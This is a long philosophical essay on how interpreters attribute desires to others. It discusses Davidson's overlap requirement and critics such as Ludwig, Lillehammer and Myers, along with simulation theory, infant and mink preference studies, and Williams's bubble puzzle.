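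Davidson's best example is a sudden loud noise, which causes a person both to believe that there is a noise and to want it to stop. But the noise alone doesn't show whether someone who hears it wants it to stop or continue. A neighbour who hears the same drill through the wall might want it to go on because the builders are finishing his kitchen. The interpreter can tell from what the two people hear and believe that they both have desires about the drill. To find out that she wants it to stop and he doesn't, the interpreter looks at what they do, such as whether they bang on the wall.

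The third premise therefore combines the claim that an interpreter must find things in the world that he and the agent both respond to with the claim that they must respond by wanting the same things. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it. On Ludwig's account, the interpreter identifies desires indirectly, by looking for behaviour he can make sense of as action and attributing whatever desires would make it reasonable, given the agent's beliefs.

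A defender of Davidson might argue that desires depend on each other as beliefs do. A belief about milk in the fridge requires other beliefs about fridges. If a desire for rust similarly required many other desires, an interpreter could argue that Vera must share many of our desires to want anything we would recognise.

Davidson said that desires depend on one another, but as Ludwig notes, he gave examples only for beliefs. Ludwig suggests some for desires. An agent should rank one of two conflicting desires above the other, have transitive preferences, and, other things equal, want whatever she knows is necessary for something else she wants. These requirements all restrict how desires fit together, and Vera can meet them as easily as anyone.

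More complicated desires provide better examples. Nobody could want revenge without minding some injury, or want to win an argument fairly without caring how people argue. But these desires require particular other attitudes, not general agreement with the interpreter, and simple desires seem to require very few. To want rust, Vera has to be able to tell rust from paint, which depends on what she believes.

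### Otto at the village fair

Otto, an imaginary villager, shares our beliefs and concepts but ranks outcomes differently. His village holds a summer fair. He and his neighbour Anna have read the same forecast and agree about what each kind of weather would do. In sunshine everybody would enjoy themselves, under cloud the afternoon would be dull, and a storm would flatten the tents and make the children cry. Anna hopes for sunshine, but Otto hopes for a storm.

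| Weather at the fair | Degree of belief, Anna and Otto | Desirability for Anna | Desirability for Otto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 0.5 | 6 | −6 |
| Cloud | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Storm | 0.2 | −15 | 15 |

Davidson's procedure works for both Anna and Otto. News that there will be no storm has a desirability of 3.75 for Anna and −3.75 for Otto, so the formula gives each of them a degree of belief of 0.2 in a storm. Both become more confident of a storm when the sky darkens, so the interpreter gives them the same word for it. He has then found that Otto hopes for a storm and Anna dreads one, without assuming any agreement about whether a storm is better than no storm.

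Suppose the interpreter tried to avoid this conclusion by taking Otto's "storm" to mean sunshine and his "sunshine" to mean a storm. Otto would then want the same weather as Anna, but he would also grow confident of sunshine whenever it thundered and believe that sunshine knocks down tents. On Davidson's principles, this translation is worse because it makes nearly all of Otto's beliefs about the weather false in order to make one of his desires familiar.

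The interpreter might accept one strange desire because Otto is otherwise ordinary, so suppose he has others. He also hopes that other people's trains will be late, their soup cold and their children ungrateful. He would rather hear a concert go wrong than go well. In each case, the interpreter can use Otto's beliefs to work out what he is talking about, and his choices to work out which outcome he wants. The evidence doesn't seem to weaken as the list grows.

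There are limits to how much Otto can reverse. If he always wanted his own plans to fail, it would be unclear what he was planning. He also has to want means to his ends, so he will buy a ticket to the fair and a raincoat to watch the storm in. He will therefore share many of Anna's desires, such as wanting the car to start. But these are desires for means that anybody might need, whatever their ends. If the overlap requirement counted these desires, almost any agent would meet it, and the interpreter would learn little from it about basic desires.

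Davidson could reply that a difference as large as Otto's needs an explanation, and that without one the interpreter should suspect that he has misunderstood Otto. The demand seems reasonable, but ignorance and confusion aren't the only possible explanations. Perhaps the villagers humiliated Otto as a boy and he has resented their pleasures ever since. Knowing this would help the interpreter understand Otto, but would give the interpreter no reason to think that Otto secretly wants a sunny day.

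Lillehammer similarly argues that even Davidson's principles may allow an agent to want Anscombe's saucer of mud, as long as the desire belongs to a broadly coherent set of attitudes and the agent generally responds to the world as we take it to be.

### From shared values to correct ones

Even if Davidson were right that Otto must share most of Anna's values, it wouldn't follow that those values were correct. If Otto moved to a village of people like himself, they would interpret one another easily and find that they agreed about storms. If agreement were enough to make values correct, storms would be good in his village for the same reason that sunshine is good in Anna's. Davidson said plainly that he was not arguing that whatever we agree on is true.

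It is easier to get from agreement to truth with beliefs than with desires. In the plainest cases, Anna and Otto believe that it is raining because it is raining. No similar fact about storms makes both of them hope for one, so Davidson needs another reason to think that values can be correct.

One of Davidson's reasons concerns sentences such as "I ought to visit my sick friend and I will". Everyone agrees that the second half is true or false. A sentence with "and" is true if and only if both halves are true, so the first half must be true or false too. This may show that value judgements have truth values, but they could all be false, as John Mackie believed. Mackie granted that ordinary people would still care about the same things. Davidson replied that since the falsehood of all value judgements doesn't matter to ordinary people, it doesn't matter to philosophers either. But value judgements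 aren't made true by people not caring whether they are false.

The question still drew attention at Davidson's centenary, when the philosopher Pascal Engel wrote about the objectivity of values and reasons in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017).

Lillehammer accepts Davidson's account of the mind for the sake of argument, and asks whether it shows that well-informed people would agree. If two people share the concept of justice, they share criteria for applying it. So if they still disagree about whether a tax is just, it seems that at least one of them must be wrong about whether the tax meets the criteria. Lillehammer thinks this overlooks three possibilities:

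- The criteria may themselves involve values. Whether it is right to pay someone a compliment may depend on whether it will do him good, and the two people may disagree about what is good for him. Or the criteria may conflict, with more than one reasonable way to balance them.
- A new case may arise that the existing criteria don't cover. People might extend the concept in different ways without either making a mistake.
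- Competent speakers may dispute the criteria. Communists, liberals and the Taliban all say they believe in justice.

On the third possibility, Davidson could say that people with different criteria have different concepts, so they aren't really disagreeing about justice. But they would still have to decide which concept should govern the tax, and Lillehammer points out that this is partly a question of value too.

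Lillehammer concludes that the argument works best for fairly formal values, such as being consistent and taking all of one's evidence into account, which Otto has. The argument doesn't establish that informed people must agree about fairness or how to treat their neighbours, and Davidson conceded that ideas of fairness and justice play no special part in working out what somebody wants. Lillehammer also quotes Lewis, who called an account like Davidson's "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true".

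### Beliefs about what there is reason to do

In *Finding Value in Davidson*, Myers (2004) asked whether Davidson could argue against scepticism about values in the same way he had argued against scepticism about the external world. If an interpreter must be as charitable about an agent's desires as about his beliefs, perhaps nobody could be mostly wrong about what is worth wanting.

Myers developed a version of this in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), written with Claudine Verheggen. Her half of the book addresses how a thought comes to be about one thing rather than another. When two people watch a match on television, the match causes their thoughts, but so do the screen and the signal in the cable. Verheggen argues that people can settle which of these causes they are thinking about only if they talk to each other about what they are responding to and understand that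 they could be mistaken. Myers applies this idea to values.

According to Ludwig, Myers starts with *normative beliefs*, which are beliefs about what counts in favour of doing something. Since these are beliefs, the interpreter should count most of them as true. Myers then argues that desires generally depend on a person's normative beliefs taken as a whole, though not every desire has to follow one. So if people must share most of their normative beliefs, they will tend to share desires too.

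This would avoid the objection about causes, since the interpreter would no longer have to find the object of a desire in what caused it. But it requires normative beliefs to be more than expressions of what a person already wants. Myers argues that they are more than this by criticising the view that wanting something is just being disposed to do whatever one thinks will make it more likely. A chess player who wants to beat good opponents may not be at all disposed to unnerve them, although she knows it would help her win. According to Myers, this is because she believes the reason to win is to develop her skill, and unnerving people wouldn't develop it.

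Ludwig replies that decision theory can explain her behaviour without any belief about reasons. Suppose developing her skill has a utility of 10 for her, and winning has no utility of its own. If fair play has a 0.8 chance of developing her skill and unnerving her opponent has a 0.1 chance, their expected utilities are 8 and 1. So she plays fair, even though unnerving her opponent would make her more likely to win. This seems right about the chess player, but it shows only that she *could* be someone whose desires don't depend on normative beliefs.

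Ludwig and Myers also disagree about what Davidson thought. Davidson wrote that the desire to win at chess competes with a person's other values, which sounds as though desires influence one another directly. Myers answers that Davidson was speaking loosely and included normative beliefs among these values. Ludwig points to a 1978 essay in which Davidson says that value judgements express desires. For example, someone who honestly says it is desirable that he stop smoking feels some inclination to stop.

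If Otto says that a storm would be a good thing, Ludwig can take him to be expressing his hope for one. On Myers's view, Otto believes that other people's misery counts in favour of a storm, and the interpreter should be reluctant to attribute so many false beliefs to him. But Otto might say instead that a storm would be dreadful and that he can't wait for it. His normative beliefs would then agree with Anna's, and only his desires would differ. Myers can allow this occasionally, but if Otto's desires always went against his normative beliefs, they wouldn't depend on those beliefs in the way Myers thinks desires must.

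Ludwig doubts that interpreting people requires sharing their normative beliefs, even if those beliefs are independent of desires. We think sticking pins in people is wrong because it hurts them. We perceive the pin and the pain, and we infer that the act is wrong from a principle about not causing harm. Other people might have a word that guides their behaviour as "wrong" guides ours but appears in different principles. An interpreter could recognise the word by its role in their lives and translate it without accepting those principles.

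Ludwig also imagines sociopaths who retire to an island and raise children who are sociopaths too. After some generations, their descendants have lost most of our moral vocabulary because they have no use for it. He thinks visitors could learn to interpret the islanders without much difficulty, and would find that they share our beliefs about evidence and prudence but few of our other normative beliefs.

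Myers could answer that this is enough agreement, since beliefs about evidence and prudence are normative too. The islanders would then not be a counterexample to his claim that interpretation requires shared normative beliefs. But an islander can be careful with evidence and prudent in pursuing his ends without caring what happens to anyone else, so the beliefs he shares with his visitors do little to limit what he wants.

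## Since the 1980s: reading different desires through similar minds

Anna can work out that Otto hopes for a storm at the fair, though she would hate one herself. In the 1980s several philosophers suggested that people can do this because other people's minds work much like their own, even when those people want different things. Grandy's principle of humanity rests on the same idea, but he proposed it as a rule for translators. Most of the newer proposals were also psychological claims about what happens in Anna's head when she thinks about Otto.

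### Mrs T and President McKinley

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the American philosopher Stephen Stich argued that when we say what someone believes, we compare her with ourselves. "She believes it is raining" means, roughly, that she is in a state like the one that would lead us to say "it is raining" and mean it. Two people's states can be alike in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that accompany them, or in what they are about.

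Stich's best-known example is Mrs T, who was a young woman when an assassin shot President McKinley in 1901. In old age she loses her memory. She still says that McKinley was assassinated, but she can't say what an assassination is or whether McKinley is dead. She says what we would say but lacks our related beliefs, so it is hard to tell whether she believes that he was assassinated. Since her memory fades gradually, there may be no particular day when she stops believing it.

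The same could happen to a desire. Suppose Mrs T says she wants to vote for Roosevelt, but no longer knows what a vote is or who Roosevelt was. She may well want something, such as to please whoever asked her, but "to vote for Roosevelt" hardly describes it.

Looking back in *Reply to Egan*, Stich describes such attributions as vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer. An owner may say her dog wants its birthday steak, while a biologist who studies what dogs understand will not mention birthdays. Stich came to doubt that a scientific psychology should describe people in these terms, though he grants in the reply that his current position is less than clear.

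On this account, an agent's desires become less determinate as the agent becomes less like the interpreter, but some differences matter more than others. Vera wants rust, which we don't, but she knows what rust is, and her desire moves her to act as our desires move us. A dog wants food, as we do, but it is unclear whether it wants beef, or meat, or the brown thing in the bowl. Vera's desires are easier to state than the dog's, even though the dog's may be closer to ours.

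### Deciding on somebody else's behalf

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed in 1986 that we understand other people by using our own minds as a model of theirs. Alvin Goldman developed this idea, which philosophers call simulation theory, in "Interpretation Psychologized" (1989). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* contrasts simulation theory with the view that we rely on a tacit psychological theory, which would require us to know a great deal about how minds work.

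Suppose Anna wants to predict what Otto will do when he hears thunder on the morning of the fair. She puts her own hopes for the afternoon aside and pretends to want a storm and to believe that one is coming. Then she decides what to do, but doesn't act on her decision. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* calls this running her decision-making "off-line". If she decides to fetch a raincoat and hurry to the fair, she predicts that Otto will do the same. She doesn't need to know any general principle about how beliefs and desires produce decisions, because her own mind produces the decision.

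Goldman offered this as an alternative to the view that interpreters assume people are rational. One of his examples came from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a taxi to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time. Mr Tees's flight left 25 minutes late, five minutes before they arrived. Of those asked, 96% said that Mr Tees would be more upset. Both men wanted to catch a flight and both missed it, so no principle of rationality implies that one should mind more. Goldman thought people answer by imagining themselves in each man's place. They might instead know a rule that near misses hurt more, but that wouldn't be a principle of rationality either.

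Goldman and Gordon disagreed about the last step of Anna's simulation. Goldman thought she has to introspect to learn what she has decided, and then attribute that decision to Otto. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* defends Gordon's view that she can simulate him without this step. On either version, she can vary what she pretends to want and how strongly, as well as what she pretends to believe, but not the decision-making itself. Her decision-making therefore has to work roughly as Otto's does.

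Simulation therefore lets Anna predict what Otto will do once she knows what he wants. To find out what he wants, she has to guess a desire, run the simulation and check whether the result matches his behaviour. But more than one guess may match, as with the man and his glass.

Goldman answered that an interpreter may assume, until she learns otherwise, that other people share her basic likings, such as those for food, love and warmth. So Anna will try water first. This assumes that desires overlap, but it is a much weaker assumption than the overlap requirement. Anna uses it to choose her first guess, and if the man turns out to want poison, she can change what she pretends to want.

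An interpreter may find it harder to put her own desires aside. In a study published in 2003, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely than those about to exercise to say thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. They seem to have attributed some of their own thirst to the hikers.

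In *Without pretense*, Tooming raises a more basic doubt about whether pretend desires are a separate kind of state from real ones. If they aren't, Anna would have to want a storm a little, at least for a moment, to simulate Otto. She could avoid this by supposing *that Otto wants* a storm and working out what follows. But then she would be using what she knows about people who want things, which she doesn't need to do according to simulation theory.

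### A creature that never fills up

Anna finds it harder to simulate a mind that works differently from hers than one that wants different things. A sea creature, for example, might want seaweed more with every mouthful. When Anna pretends to want seaweed, she imagines eating until she has had enough, so she wrongly predicts that the creature will eventually stop, even though she is right about what it wants.

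After a few mistakes she could correct for this by assuming that the creature's appetite grows as it eats. But the correction would come from a theory about the creature, not from her own decision-making. Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that all simulation relies on theory in this way. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on how much physics he knows. Robins calls this kind of objection the "threat of collapse".

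Goldman replied that a person and a bridge work differently, whereas two people make decisions by the same kind of process. If Anna starts with the right pretend beliefs and desires, her mind will process them as Otto's processes his, whether or not she knows how. That seems a good reply in Otto's case, but it doesn't help Anna interpret the sea creature.

Critics argued that simulation fails with ordinary people too. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their own ticket, and the others took whichever one the seller handed them. When later asked to sell their tickets back, people who had chosen theirs wanted almost $9 on average, and the others about $2. Stich and Shaun Nichols argued in 1992 that people who hear about this experiment don't expect the result. If they were simulating the ticket holders, their own minds should have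 shown the same quirk, but if they were predicting from a theory, the theory may leave it out.

Defenders of simulation answered that reading a short description doesn't put anyone in the position of a person who has picked a ticket and carried it around. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since defenders can blame any wrong prediction on wrong inputs. Stich and Nichols discuss the replies in *Second Thoughts on Simulation* (1995).

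### What Squirrel likes

A theory of other minds need not be complicated. In *The Child as Econometrician* (2014), Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues suggest that children assume something like a model economists use to study shoppers. Each option has a utility for the person choosing, and options with higher utility are more likely to be chosen, though not certain to be. If U(i) is the utility of option i, then

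chance of choosing i = e^U(i) / (e^U(1) + e^U(2) + …)

where the sum covers all the options. A child who accepts this can reason backwards from choices to utilities by Bayes' rule, which means favouring the utilities that would have made the choices likely.

Lucas and colleagues applied the model to an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman with three- and four-year-olds. A puppet called Squirrel took five red discs out of a box. For some children the box held nothing but discs, for others half the toys were discs, and for the rest only 18% were. The child then saw a disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and picked the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice with different toys, so guessing would give the right toy 0.67 times on average. The middle columns below give the chance of Squirrel's taking five discs, first if he is indifferent and then if a disc has a utility of 2 for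 him and a flower 0. (The utilities are invented.)

| Discs in the box | Chance of five discs if Squirrel is indifferent | Chance of five discs if he likes them | Average number of times, out of two, that children picked the toy he had taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 0.09 | 1.67 |

The rarer the discs were, the more strongly Squirrel's choices suggested that he wanted them, and the more often children said he did. The children saw the same toys in all three conditions, so their own tastes can't explain the difference.

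Children also seem to judge how strongly someone wants something. Lucas and colleagues describe a study by Hu and others in which 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had chosen B more times than A, but 86% of the children said it would prefer A to B.

Adults reason similarly about more complicated choices. In a 2017 paper, Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp asked people to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. For example, choosing a bag with only a caramel over a bag with five other sweets is stronger evidence that somebody likes caramels than choosing a bag with a caramel and five other sweets. A model that inferred utilities from choices predicted the rankings well.

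These results fit the view that people use a theory of choice, but they don't rule out simulation. A child could imagine having different preferences for discs and see which would make her pick what Squirrel picked. Either way, she assumes that Squirrel tends to take what he wants, and she doesn't have to want it herself.

### Broccoli and crackers

None of those experiments required anyone to attribute a desire that conflicted with their own. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested whether infants could attribute such a desire. They studied 81 children of about 14 months and 78 of about 18 months. Each child tasted raw broccoli and goldfish crackers, and 93% preferred the crackers. Then the experimenter tasted both, saying "Mmm!" with a happy face at one and "Eww!" with a disgusted face at the other. For half the children she liked the crackers, and for the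 other half she liked the broccoli. She then held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

When she liked crackers, most children who gave her anything gave her crackers (72% at 14 months and 76% at 18 months). When she liked broccoli, 69% of the older children gave her broccoli, but only one of the eight younger children who responded did. The older children weren't just getting rid of the food they disliked, or they would have given her broccoli in both conditions.

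The study's numbers are small for such a famous result. Two-thirds of the 14-month-olds gave the experimenter nothing, especially when she liked broccoli, so the claim that they expect everyone to share their tastes rests on seven infants who handed over crackers. The success at 18 months came mostly from the older half of that group, who were wrong only 8% of the time when the experimenter liked broccoli, compared with 50% for the younger half.

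Later work supports the finding about younger infants better than the finding about older ones. In *Learning to reason about desires*, Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015) gave a similar test to 55 infants under 18 months, using several pairs of foods. The experimenter always liked the food the infant didn't. Only 15 infants gave her the food she liked, while 34 gave her the other one and six gave her nothing. In *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, Hobbs and Spelke (2015) cite two studies that found the older infants' success fragile.

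Parents also tend to report that the ability appears later. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) collected parents' reports in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*. According to these reports, about half of children understand by 28 or 29 months that other people can have different desires. Parents may miss what a careful experiment can detect, but handing over the right food could also take less understanding than the parents had in mind.

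The younger infants' mistake doesn't show that they fail to see people as having goals. As *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* recounts, Amanda Woodward let infants of five and nine months watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the new toy than when it reached for the old toy in its new place, as if they expected it to go for the same toy again. They did not do this when a non-human grasping device reached for the toys. In Hobbs and Spelke's experiments, 14-month-olds also noticed which of two toys a woman was reaching for. But when she could no longer see the toys and asked for help, they didn't use what they had seen to give her the right one, whereas two-year-olds did.

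### Giving up the assumption that everyone agrees

Lucas and colleagues think a 14-month-old may be drawing a sensible conclusion from too little evidence. An infant has mostly seen the choices of her own family, whose tastes are much like hers. The hypothesis that everyone likes the same things explains those choices about as well as the hypothesis that each person has her own tastes, and it is simpler, so it is more probable under Bayes' rule. As she sees more choices, the small disagreements add up until the simpler hypothesis no longer fits.

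Doan and colleagues tested this by training the 40 infants who had failed their first test. Half of them watched two adults who liked different toys, and half watched two adults who liked the same toys. Straight after the training, seven of the 20 infants in each group passed a new food test. A day later, 15 of the 20 who had seen adults like different toys passed, compared with seven of the other 20. The groups were small, and the training oddly had no immediate effect. But both groups had the same practice with foods and requests, so seeing adults like different toys probably made the difference.

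If this is right, infants begin with something like the overlap requirement and learn that it is false. But they may not think of it as a claim about other people's desires. Doan and colleagues mention that an infant might simply think crackers are better than broccoli and assume anybody would want the better food.

Even an older child who hands over the broccoli might think of desires in much this way. She could think that crackers are good for her to eat and broccoli is good for the experimenter to eat, without seeing any conflict. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) argue that a child needs the idea of a subjective desire only when two people want incompatible things. For example, one person wants the cat to eat a cracker and not the broccoli, and the other wants the reverse. It can't be simply good and also not good that the cat eats the cracker, so the child has to understand that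 it is good from one person's point of view and not from the other's. They found that three-year-olds can follow such cases.

Proft (2021) also found that three-year-olds are better at saying what someone wants when desires conflict than at saying what someone wrongly believes. However, they struggled when they had to choose the more desired option themselves in a competition.

Otto's desire for other people's misery is even harder to understand as a response to something good. *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, by Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), examines "wicked" desires, whose objects seem desirable only to the person who has them. As the title suggests, children can attribute these desires before they can attribute false beliefs. So a young child could probably understand that Otto wants it to rain on the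 fair before she could understand that he is wrong about the forecast.

Davidson might point out that the children in these experiments have a lot in common with the people they are interpreting. They know what a cracker is, and they recognise disgust because their own faces show it in the same way. The experiments show that a child can attribute a few desires she doesn't share, which Davidson never denied, but leave open how well she would interpret somebody who disagreed with her about nearly everything.

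### What a mink will pay

Animals are a harder test, because they can't say what they want and their faces are difficult to read. In "Frustrations of fur-farmed mink" (2001), Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough made 16 farmed mink work to enter seven compartments. Six of these held either a pool of water, a raised platform, a second nest, unfamiliar objects, toys or a tunnel, and the seventh was empty. The mink had to push open a door to enter each compartment, and the researchers gradually added weight to the doors.

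The mink pushed hardest for the pool. When the researchers shut them out of it for a day, the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose about as much as when they went without food. Shutting them out of the second nest or the empty compartment had no such effect.

The researchers found this out by assuming that a mink will work harder for something it wants more. They used the empty compartment to check that the mink weren't simply pushing doors to see what was behind them. They didn't need to want a swim themselves, and imagining themselves as mink would have been a poor guide, since someone who did that might well have chosen the warm nest. Their comparison with hunger did rely on a desire that mink share with people, but anything else mink were already known to want badly would have worked as well.

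It is less clear why the mink wanted the pool. They might have wanted to swim, to look for prey or just to get wet. The researchers could distinguish some of these desires by offering a bath too shallow to swim in or water with a lid on it. But as Stich would expect, there may be no fact about whether a mink wants "to swim" or something we have no word for, even if it plainly wants the pool more than the nest.

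The method's success also doesn't settle what makes it true that a mink wants the pool. Interpretationists and people who think that desires are representations in the head would disagree about that, but they would make the same predictions about which doors the mink will open.

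## 2016 to 2023: interpreting an agent as responsive to reasons

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Robert Williams, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, proposed an account of what makes it true that an agent wants one thing and not another. On his theory, an agent has the beliefs and desires that would make her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. Rationality, in his sense, includes responding to reasons as well as being consistent.

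### Sally, the tomato and the mud

Williams starts with perception and action. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms up. On his view, a particular bend represents a particular temperature because the strip's function is to bend that way at that temperature. Likewise, a state of a person's visual system represents a round red thing if its function is to be produced by round red things. A state that controls movement represents raising a hand if its function is to make the hand go up.

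Beliefs and desires need a different account. In his summary of the book, Williams (2021) gives the example of Harry, who wants world peace. Harry's mind is working properly, but he has too little influence to bring peace about. Williams therefore takes the contents of perception and action as given, and asks which beliefs and desires would best connect them. He explains the meanings of words last, by the conventions people have for expressing their thoughts.

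*Structural rationality* is consistency among an agent's attitudes, such as wanting the means to her ends. *Substantive rationality* is having the attitudes her reasons support. Pautz (2021) illustrates the difference with Sally, an ancestor of ours who has no language. She sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We could interpret her as believing that a tomato is there and wanting to eat it, or as believing that a lump of mud is there and wanting to eat mud. She is structurally rational on both interpretations. But her perception represents something red and round, which gives her no reason to believe that mud is there, so she is more rational overall on the tomato interpretation.

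Only Sally's reasons for *belief* matter here. Once the interpreter accepts that she believes it is a tomato, a desire for mud no longer explains why she picked it, so he can reject that explanation without asking whether mud is worth eating.

If Sally walks past some tomatoes, scoops mud out of a ditch and eats it, an interpreter may have to ask whether it is irrational to want mud. She may want it for its own sake, or she may take it for food although it looks and smells like mud. If wanting mud is not irrational, the first interpretation is clearly better. If it is, the interpreter has to weigh an unreasonable desire against an unreasonable belief. According to Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, Williams is agnostic about whether a basic desire for a saucer of mud is irrational, and leaves the question to people who study what we have reason to do.

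### The bubble puzzle

Williams added substantive rationality because he thought structural rationality ruled out far too few interpretations. In *Representational Scepticism* (2016), he developed a brief argument of Lewis's into what he called the *bubble puzzle*.

Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of his reach. He hits the near end, the notes fly up and he catches them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in an ordinary world. But suppose he instead believes everything more than a few hundred miles away is an empty void, and wants to be rich in a world like that. He would have just as good a reason to hit the seesaw.

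To show that this works for all of Karl's behaviour, Williams sorts possible worlds into cells. Two worlds share a cell if they agree on every piece of evidence Karl could get and every action he could take, so an ordinary world and a void world that are alike near Karl share a cell. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of an action depends only on the probabilities and values of the cells. The value of a cell is the average value of its worlds, weighted by their probabilities. The interpreter can therefore change Karl's attitudes to the worlds within a cell in any way that preserves the cell's total probability and average value.

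Here are four interpretations of Karl's attitudes to the cell in which he hits the seesaw and gets the money. The numbers are invented, and the cell has a total probability of 0.5 on each interpretation.

| Interpretation | Degree of belief, ordinary world | Utility, ordinary world | Degree of belief, void world | Utility, void world | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beliefs and desires | 0.49 | 10 | 0.01 | −40 | 9 |
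| Believes in the void | 0.01 | −40 | 0.49 | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary beliefs, doesn't care what is outside | 0.49 | 9 | 0.01 | 9 | 9 |
| No opinions or cares about what is outside | none | none | none | none | 9 |

In the first row, the value of the cell is (0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × −40) / 0.5 = 9. The second row swaps the two worlds, and the third gives both the average utility. In the fourth, Karl has attitudes to the cell as a whole but not to the worlds within it.

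The four interpretations will keep agreeing about what Karl should do, however much evidence he gets and however long the interpreter watches. Anything he could learn is either true in every world in a cell or false in every one, so it can change how likely he thinks the cell is, but not how likely he thinks its worlds are relative to each other.

Suppose Karl writes every week to his sister, who lives on another continent. He worries when her letters are late and sends money when they mention a leaking roof. On the fourth interpretation, he has no beliefs about his sister that go beyond what reaches him, and his only desire about her is that pleasant letters arrive.

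The size of the bubble depends on what counts as Karl's immediate evidence and action. It may be as small as a windowless room, or include the stars if he can see them. Someone who thinks we perceive only our own sensations will draw it around Karl himself. Williams thinks everyone faces some version of the puzzle.

Williams also found a gap in Lewis's argument. Lewis swapped an ordinary world with a void world in a single cell, which works in Jeffrey's theory. But Lewis accepted *causal decision theory*, in which an agent considers how likely each background condition is and what her action would lead to under each. Suppose Karl thinks he is as likely as not to hit the seesaw, and that if he doesn't, an ordinary world is worth 0 and a void world −40. The probability of a void is then 0.02 whatever he does, and hitting the seesaw is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × −40 = 9. If the interpreter swaps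 only the two worlds in which Karl hits it, the probability of a void rises to 0.5, and hitting the seesaw is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × −40 = −15. But Williams shows that swapping the backgrounds in all the worlds, whether or not Karl hits the seesaw, restores the original values. The probability of a void is then 0.98, and hitting the seesaw is worth 9 again.

Substantive rationality excludes the second row because Karl has good evidence that the world continues beyond the horizon. It also counts against the fourth, because a reasonable person with Karl's evidence would have some opinion about what is out there. The third row is harder to exclude because this Karl, like the one who wanted only good evidence that the children were eating, has reasonable beliefs. If he has reason to care about his sister, and not only about her letters, he is more rational under the first row, but the interpreter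 is then relying on a claim about what is worth caring about.

### Whether perception could solve the puzzle

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers calls the appeal to substantive rationality "overkill". He thinks Williams could solve the puzzle with his existing account of perception. If Sally can see that two trees are a metre apart, she can use the same notion of distance to think about things far away. If she can see for 100 metres, she can combine shorter distances to think that something is 200 metres away, and her thought will be about a place outside the bubble.

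In his *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams doubts that perception settles this much. His account specifies what a whole perceptual state represents, such as that two trees are a metre apart, but not what each part of the state represents. Suppose there is a relation that holds between things near Sally when they are a metre apart, but between things far from her under some quite different condition. Everything that has caused her perceptions of distance would fit that relation as well as it fits the ordinary one. One could even extend the bubble to cover the surroundings of all her ancestors. If her notion of distance might stand for this relation, she can't reliably think about distances outside the bubble by adding metres together.

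Williams admits that a richer theory of perception might solve the problem, but he prefers to assume less about perception and more about rationality. Chalmers prefers the reverse, which has one advantage for interpreting desires. Suppose Karl thinks in something like an inner language, and perception helps fix what its words stand for. If an inner sentence meaning "my sister is well" plays the role of a desire in his mind, then he wants her to be well. The interpreter can therefore reject the third row of the table without deciding whether sisters are worth caring about.

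Chalmers also argues that we can easily imagine entirely amoral agents, and easily interpret them when we meet them. An agent who never learned from experience would be only a little harder to imagine, but one who rejected the simplest deductions, or who systematically avoided the means to her ends, would be much harder. He concludes that deduction and means-end reasoning matter much more than morality to our thinking about agents, and doubts that morality helps determine what an agent's attitudes are about.

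Otto, who hopes for a storm at the village fair, seems to support Chalmers's point that amoral agents are easy to interpret. Buchanan and Dogramaci report that Williams counts acting morally among the demands of rationality, in which case Otto's malice makes him less rational. But Williams can still accept that Otto is malicious. As Pautz says in a review of Williams's book for the journal *Mind*, the theory implies only that the correct interpretation keeps irrationality to a minimum, so people can still have some irrational beliefs and desires. An Otto who wanted sunshine and misread every thunderclap would be far more irrational. Williams can therefore agree with Chalmers about amoral agents. But Chalmers's point still makes it harder to see why morality should be one of the standards, if interpreters can manage so well without it.

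### Overlap with what is worth wanting

On Williams's theory, an interpreter asks whether Vera has reason to want rust, even if he finds it dull himself. This answers the problem raised by the ascetic and the hedonist, who disagreed about why Karl spent the winter in an unheated hut. Karl's desires depend on facts about his reasons, and those facts are the same whoever is interpreting him, so an interpreter with bad values will misread him.

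But if everyone had reason to want the same things, the interpreter would presume that agents want those things, rather than whatever the interpreter wants. The strength of this presumption depends on what reasons there are. If every basic desire is as reasonable as every other, it favors no desire over another. If people have reason to want their own health, other people's happiness and little else, the interpreter would need more evidence to conclude that Vera loves rust than that she wants to be healthy.

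Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that Williams needs the more demanding version. They think the theory has trouble on both of the views about evidence that they consider.

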